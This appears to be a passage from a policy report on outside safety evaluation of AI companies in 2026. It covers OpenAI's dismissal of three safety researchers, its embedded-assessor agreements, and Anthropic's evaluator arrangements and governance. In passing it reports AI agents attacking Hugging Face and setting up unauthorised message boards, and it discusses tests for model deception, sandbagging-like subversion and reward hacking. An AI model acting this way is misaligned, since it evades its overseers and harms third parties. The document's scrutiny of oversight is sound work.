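The same 2025 account gives a better precedent for handling findings. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the model. It recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. This is close to a mandatory response, but OpenAI did it voluntarily and can stop at any time.

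### Three dismissals

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. He worked on keeping models "monitorable", so that people can still catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. About five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

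The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, answered on October 8 with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information for an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their own work. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody had ever put that allegation to them.

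The three researchers' cases differ. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. He said the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

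Balesni, who had co-founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. He said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied it. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about his work, he checked with his managers, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

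According to the letter, Wang's case had nothing to do with outside evaluators. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied publicly on October 9 in a note from its research leaders, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. *Controversy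 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also sent staff an internal memo.

The letter went straight to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, without a manager summarising it first. But the public reply came from the company's management, whose decision the researchers were disputing.

### What nobody outside can check

OpenAI's silence on the details is plausible, since employers rarely publish evidence against former staff. But outsiders have no evidence to examine for its most serious claim, the breach "beyond" the letter, and OpenAI carried out the investigation itself. The researchers' account is equally one-sided. Korbak's version of what he heard in the meeting rests on his word, and his view of the real motive is an inference.

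Some of the evidence favours OpenAI's denial. The researchers themselves wrote that they had been free to disagree openly until the week of the dismissals, and that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Concern about safety was evidently common at the company, so it cannot have been enough by itself to get someone dismissed. Contact with outsiders combined with criticism on a commercially sensitive subject may be more likely to lead to dismissal.

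The two sides also disagree about whether the policies are clear. OpenAI's leaders say they are, while the letter describes internal policies on the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time". The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If OpenAI published the rules as they stood in August, with their dates, outsiders could judge whether a careful employee would have known the limits. The company could do this without discussing anyone's conduct. METR's staff know what Korbak told them, but probably not whether he had permission to say it.

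### Why an evaluator needs staff who will talk

During the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model behind the attack. It could request data only if it already knew the data existed. OpenAI's staff explained how they had selected the early transcripts, and one researcher helped METR check 18.8 million other entries from the system the agents had used as a message board. METR spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

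Several of them also told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The agreement had excluded the question of a broader pattern, but METR included the remark in a footnote to its report. The staff were not revealing a secret, since OpenAI had already described the earlier message boards at a security conference. Still, remarks like this are how an evaluator learns that the agreed scope is too narrow.

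Fear could quickly stop problems from reaching METR this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all nine interviewees know of a problem and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it. If they decide independently, METR has about an 87% chance of hearing about it. If each person's chance falls to 5%, METR's falls to about 37%. Real colleagues would not decide independently, because they would all have heard about the same dismissals, which makes it more likely that nobody speaks.

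An evaluator would have trouble noticing the change. METR's redaction statement covers material that a company removed from a draft, but not information that no employee mentioned. NASA's leaders had the same difficulty with the staff who kept quiet about Starliner.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI's staff are afraid. Balesni said that former colleagues worried about the company searching their personal phones for messages to outsiders, but his account is second-hand, and he has a stake in the dispute. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. The fear that the company would use the dismissals to drop METR has not come true. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones reported.

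OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling these conversations. METR works with Anthropic, Google and Meta too, and a technical detail an employee lets slip could be very valuable to any of them. Some limit is necessary, and employees need to know it beforehand. Whistleblower protection would help little here, because it is designed for people who report wrongdoing, and a researcher who explains to METR how a dataset was put together has not reported anything.

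A company can make the limits clear by naming the employees an evaluator may interview, as OpenAI did for some of its November assessors. Those employees then know they are allowed to talk, but the company can leave out the person who has the most to tell the evaluator.

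## OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, and OpenAI was still answering for its agents' attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on what such an arrangement would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees. It says evaluators should keep editorial control and be able to speak promptly and directly to the company's board. Redactions should be time-limited and cover only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The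 letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unfavourable report.

On November 16 OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the agreements to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. thezvi pointed out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

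### Four assignments

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment (their training to act as the developers intend) or that of successor models. OpenAI's announcement lists four claims for Apollo to test: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

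METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. In October METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics thezvi quoted, called the scope "extremely narrow". The largest run is a sensible place to start, but an incident involving a different model could fall outside the assignment. OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on a second, broader review of the company's monitoring.

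Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without properly doing the task). It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with transcripts of earlier runs and documents in which the company argues that a model is safe enough. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this is not comparable to employee-level access.

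Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour.

Of the four assignments, Goodfire's looks the least like an outside assessment. In its announcement, OpenAI named its own researchers as the "primary audience" and said they would use the findings to make improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought the assignment looked like contract work, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may still make models safer, but if Goodfire had to judge a training run it had helped correct, it would be reviewing its own work.

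### What the assessors can publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and whether subversive reasoning can be detected. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. If OpenAI has confidential evidence removed, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to check them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

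Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That covers much more than the open letter's list, because nearly everything Transluce sees on site will be non-public. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish which extra access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

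These rights improve on the terms of the summer's monitoring review, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. A reader who knows that evidence is missing can treat a conclusion with more caution, but cannot check whether the missing evidence supports it.

Transluce also agreed not to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its staff found that an internal model deceives its testers and that OpenAI's evaluations miss this, they could tell the company but could not publish the finding. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the agreements, that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise during internal use, long before release.

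OpenAI has a reason for the restriction, since results on an unreleased model could reveal to competitors what it is about to launch. Delaying publication until release would address most of that concern. Transluce mentions no such delay in its account, and a model that OpenAI never releases would remain outside the public record.

Transluce declined payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and supply devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for security and confidentiality is reasonable when outsiders will see unreleased models, but OpenAI could abuse the conflict-of-interest check by treating a researcher's past dispute with the company as a conflict.

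### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It cannot publish information from those interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two days during a training run. Apollo can ask OpenAI for a formal statement and publish the fact if it gets one. It can also look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If OpenAI declines and the records are unavailable, Apollo cannot report the remark, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

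The rule helps readers because an engineer's remark may be wrong or out of date, whereas a company takes a much larger risk by signing a false statement. The rule also stops an assessor from basing a serious accusation on gossip.

The value of a refusal depends on how much Apollo can say about it. Readers would ask questions if Apollo reported that OpenAI had declined to attest to one statement about monitoring. They would learn almost nothing if Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined some attestations, since the company could have refused some statements because they were false and others because they were embarrassing.

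Employees outside the authorised group can still approach Apollo's staff, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing therefore cannot use this route. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier, at least two of them in a dispute over contact with outside organisations, which gives employees some reason not to approach Apollo. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally.

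### Transluce's escalation channel

Transluce's agreement includes a process for raising disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions of the work. Transluce's staff could use it if, for example, OpenAI refused to show them the results of a deception test.

1. Transluce raises the refusal with its contact person at OpenAI.

2. If the contact person cannot settle it, the dispute can go to OpenAI's executives.

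3. It can then go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company.

4. If this is not enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

The last step matters most because it does not depend on anyone at the company to relay or describe the complaint. It nearly meets the open letter's demand for unfiltered communication with boards. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, including those about internal-only models. Members could compare the public version with the full one to see what OpenAI had removed, much as members of Congress can compare the classified and unclassified versions of a weapons report.

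The channel has no published deadlines, which is a serious weakness in such a short project. If the contact person, the executives and the committee each took a week, the dispute would use up half of Transluce's six weeks, and Transluce could get its test results with too little time left to analyse them. NASA's dissent procedure has no fixed deadline either, but NASA's engineers do not lose access to the project after six weeks.

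The steps also concern the conditions of the assessment. If Transluce concludes that OpenAI's deception tests are inadequate, the company and the committee will learn this from the findings, but Transluce's published terms do not require anyone to respond to them or require a model's release to wait for the report.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

Transluce will describe its working conditions in a standard format called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group that publishes the standard. METR used it for its spring report on four AI companies, and SecureBio has adopted it too.

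AEF-1 includes a checklist that the evaluator completes. One condition is that the company under examination "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another is that the evaluator disclosed potential conflicts of interest, such as shares in the company or staff who also work for it or for a direct competitor. The checklist lets readers compare evaluations done on different terms. It works only if the evaluator answers honestly, and it does not require the AI company to promise anything.

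Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard leaves out obvious conflicts. The standard's employment question covers only people who work for the AI company or a competitor while they work on the evaluation. Someone who left the company a month ago, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He points to a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to its spring report, which covered OpenAI. The checklist did not show the earlier job. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

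His criticism of the employment question is convincing, and the problem would be easy to fix. Former employees are useful evaluators because they know where to look, so a rule excluding them would probably do more harm than good. Extending the disclosure period by a few years would let readers take the connection into account without excluding these evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which could partly address the problem if they apply to moves between OpenAI and its assessors.

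The standard also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. This could matter for Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and gained access to OpenAI's internal models in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue its work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investment alone is weak evidence of influence, though OpenAI has commercial reasons to check for it.

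A checklist can do least about the prospect of future access. An evaluator with no payment, shareholding or job offer to disclose may still soften a report to secure another invitation. Transluce and OpenAI have already agreed that they intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of its second.

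### Can the Safety and Security Committee act?

The committee is the only body named in Transluce's agreement that can overrule OpenAI's management, and it may be the only reader outside the company for findings on internal-only models. Its power comes from OpenAI's October 2025 conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the conversion in return for 20 concessions.

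According to Not For Private Gain (2026), published by a group that opposed the restructuring, the committee gained oversight of safety and security in developing and deploying models, and the power to require measures that reduce risk, up to halting a release. Directors of the company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. On paper, these powers are stronger than any held by the congressional recipients of the Pentagon's test reports, who cannot stop production by themselves.

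The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for data had also delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted.

This is the best evidence that the committee is more than a formality, but the testimony came from the committee's own chair, and outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A delay could have meant two days to finish paperwork or two months to repair a safeguard. The lack of resistance also means little if the requests were easy for OpenAI to meet.

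The text of the committee's rights is not public either. OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could, for example, order the company to stop using a model internally or to show Transluce a disputed test result.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a cyber evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The Hugging Face attack followed two weeks later. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation, but has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

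The group also found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people for its grants and general operations. The committee's members are part-time directors who may have to read reports as long as METR and Redwood's 61-page report on monitoring. Without technical staff, members who received a similar report from Transluce would probably ask OpenAI's managers to explain it. Management could then influence how members interpreted the findings, even though it had no power to edit them.

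Some of this criticism relies on missing information, and the committee might have help that OpenAI has not announced. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the resources and personnel it reasonably needs. OpenAI could easily answer the criticism by publishing how many people work for the committee.

Committee members can also have divided loyalties. In September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so any other committee member had duties to both. The same person may have to halt a launch as a committee member and then explain the lost revenue as a company director. The agreements required a second director who serves only the Foundation within a year of the restructuring, but OpenAI had not named one by September. A second independent director would help, but would not give the committee an independent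 majority if it had more than three members.

One practical benefit of dual membership is that a director who sits on the company's board hears about its plans early. A committee made up only of outsiders could be freer to object but know less about when to do so. Direct reports from assessors could supply some of that missing information, so receiving them unredacted is more valuable to this committee than it would be to one with its own inspectors.

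Not For Private Gain also asks OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a stock market listing, which the company reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner. After a listing, investors could react to any delay the committee imposed, as they do when an auditor resigns.

### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Former OpenAI safety researchers judged the agreements mainly against Altman's earlier statements. Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI until his dismissal, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that auditors would serve their purpose only if they had employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

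Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and scope during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He thought Altman had already settled the question publicly. According to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers said the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. Their dismissal gives them a motive to criticise the company, but the assessors' own terms also show that the access falls short of the pledge.

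Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, identified two practical gaps. Only two of the four assessors seemed to her to be really allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor who could read them might find a problem that nobody had thought to mention. thezvi added that none of the assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

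Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Ordinary employees can follow an unexpected lead by asking a colleague a question without approval or reading discussions outside their own project. Most people would expect "employee-like" to include this freedom, which the assessors lack, so the agreements do not fulfil the pledge. The limits may still be defensible, since OpenAI can reasonably argue that employees do not see everything either and that restricting access to the task is normal security practice.

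Transluce described its pilot as a first step, and Apollo called its own an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Both had wanted more. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and Stosz had signed the September letter in their personal capacities, and Apollo had argued that meaningful testing needs employee-equivalent access. They may have reasoned that six weeks or four months inside OpenAI would teach them more than holding out for better terms, and that publishing the limits would push OpenAI to relax them. The risk is that OpenAI gets credit for independent assessment now and has less reason to improve the terms later. Calvin thought the projects were reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a step towards better-scoped assessments.

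The length of the projects makes that condition important. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. A continuous assessor could return to an unanswered finding, but Transluce has to leave after six weeks and would need a new agreement to do so.

Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, so their work should run into mid-January 2027. Apollo's four months of work cannot end before mid-March. Their first full reports are therefore likely in 2027, and will show how many redactions OpenAI asked for and whether it refused any attestations. OpenAI and Transluce intend a follow-up of about eight weeks, which would include information on how test results inform model release decisions.

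## Anthropic's outside evaluators and the bodies that could hear them

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to bring embedded evaluators into the companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI then matched the promise. Amodei said these outsiders should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

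Anthropic now works with the consulting company Accenture and with METR and SecureBio, which both reviewed earlier Anthropic risk reports. The three evaluators' terms differ so much that a judgement about one does not apply to the others.

### The Accenture agreement

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI firm that Accenture bought, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models in training, follow decisions about release and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. None of OpenAI's November assignments includes checking whether the company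 keeps its safety commitments.

Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. This means it chose its evaluator before anyone had settled the reporting line.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for evaluation, while Accenture describes it more loosely as investment in AI safety. Neither description specifies how much will go toward examining Anthropic's own models. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

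### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The open letter on embedded evaluators appeared on the day of the announcement and had over 200 signatures by October. Besides addressing access and publication, it says AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, and that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It also says payment should not depend on the findings.

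Accenture fails the test of commercial independence from Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use the coding tool Claude Code, in that tool's largest deployment to date. The companies also agreed to invest jointly in a center inside Accenture to design new products. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it could damage a product that its consultants sell.

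Marc Warner runs Faculty, and so is in charge of its evaluators, but he is also chief technology officer of Accenture, which profits from Claude. He told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

Accenture's size is the best argument in its favor. Even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue, so the firm could afford to lose the contract. But the people who handle a client depend on it far more than their firm does. Enron provided well under 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, and Andersen still took Carl Bass off the account.

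Anthropic told reporters that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic made this concession when it announced the payment. The concession covers the fee but not the joint business group, which Anthropic could have avoided by choosing a different evaluator. Nothing published suggests that the fee depends on what Accenture finds.

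### METR's terms

METR negotiated for more freedom. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Three days later, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions.

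On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic may share architecture details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The team also cannot share its work with other METR staff, including those on other projects with Anthropic.

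METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Except on the excluded subjects, Anthropic's staff may also talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. At OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on its list of authorised interviewees. At least on paper, an engineer who casually mentions a broken monitor to the evaluators is therefore safer at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

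METR is the only evaluator with these rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can dispute in public. The top tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

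Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. Accenture appears to be one of them, since Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. If so, Accenture, which Anthropic pays, also needs its permission to publish, which falls well short of Amodei's "without editorial control". A trial period is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but Anthropic could protect them with the same narrow redactions it accepted from METR.

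### Doubts about METR

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses concerns about company money but not about investors or personal connections.

METR has some connections to Anthropic. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the center in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Such links are common in a small field, and they do not show that anyone influenced a report. They are also weaker than Accenture's, because METR earns nothing when Anthropic sells more.

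METR's dependence on access is a bigger concern, as it is at OpenAI. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Pooled and government funding

Anthropic had already proposed a different approach in a June 2026 policy framework. According to The Decoder, the framework would require developers of the most capable models to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. Accenture could hardly qualify as Anthropic's evaluator under this rule while their joint business group exists.

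*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a pooled fund might work. Each leading AI company would pay in a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. At that rate, a company that spent $19 billion would owe about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

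The amounts are modest next to what Anthropic has promised to spend with Accenture. At 0.05% of capital spending, a company would owe $200 million only if it spent $400 billion a year. For the largest companies, at least, giving up the choice of evaluator is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to pooling than money. Each company also has a reason to let its rivals join first.

A fund would not give assessors access, since a company could pay its share and still refuse to open its records. The authors suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money, which would leave the companies with some influence at the start. Government money would remove that influence but make evaluators dependent on the government, and the Secretary of Defense has cut the staff of the Pentagon's own testing office. A levy fixed in law and paid to a body outside both industry and the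 executive branch would protect evaluators best, but it needs legislation.

The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that, for now, Anthropic funds Accenture and has discussed pilots with nonprofits, including METR, that cover their own costs.

### The first findings

The reports METR has published on Anthropic since October came from work that began before the new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

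In the second, much deeper examination, METR studied data on training, computing and unreleased models and interviewed staff between August 12 and October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI doing part of the research.

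Readers can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The safety argument is plausible, but a company with no interest in safety would make the same redactions, so outsiders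 cannot tell how much weight each reason carried.

METR's Ajeya Cotra had foreseen part of this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay from September (Cotra, 2026). She argued that it was too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant applies agreed rules, so readers can trust the result without seeing the private records. An AI evaluator has to invent much of the method, so other researchers need the evidence to judge whether the method was sound. Under the October terms, Anthropic could again remove most of the same evidence if the narrow categories for redaction include whatever could help a competitor train models faster.

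In its third report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra went further and wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

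McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy. A senior person had answered quickly and in public, but he did so voluntarily and set no date for the analysis. The disagreement over the threshold is a better test of whether Anthropic tolerates bad news than the publication of the speedup, because investors in a company preparing to sell shares may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed.

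### Who inside Anthropic would decide

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its rules for models that could cause a catastrophe, and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer applies it. Under version 2.2, from 2025, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They had to share the decision and their reasons with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they did not need either body's approval.

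Anthropic's staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a route to the board for complaints about the officer. It also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it was following its main procedures. The reporting route was for staff, and METR's team members are not staff, although they have desks and laptops at the company.

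Two co-founders have held the officer's job, first McCandlish and then, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan. They know the company well, but they have much more at stake in a launch than a NASA technical authority does in a flight.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the details of these procedures may differ now. Version 3 introduced regular risk reports and provided for outside experts to review them in some circumstances, with few or no redactions. It also dropped the company's commitments to stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes this change. Dropping the commitments also weakens outside reviewers, because a finding that Anthropic has crossed a threshold matters less if the company no longer has to stop.

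The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, though its trustees own no shares in the company. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The Trust cannot delay a launch itself, but a director who ignored a serious warning might have to answer to it.

Press accounts of METR's terms cover publication in detail but mention no right to take a finding to the board, the Trust or the officer. The published descriptions of Accenture's and SecureBio's work mention none either. METR could presumably write to a director, but nobody has promised a reply. OpenAI does better here, because Transluce can take a dispute over its working conditions to the Safety and Security Committee, which also receives its unredacted findings and can halt a release. Anthropic is stronger than OpenAI on publication and access to staff.

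The Trust would be a good recipient for the full version of METR's November report. The trustees could read the evidence without revealing it to competitors, and they do not profit from keeping it secret. They would probably need technical staff to help interpret it, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what much of it meant. Anthropic could give the Trust this role without waiting for a law or a standard.

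### A route through the courts

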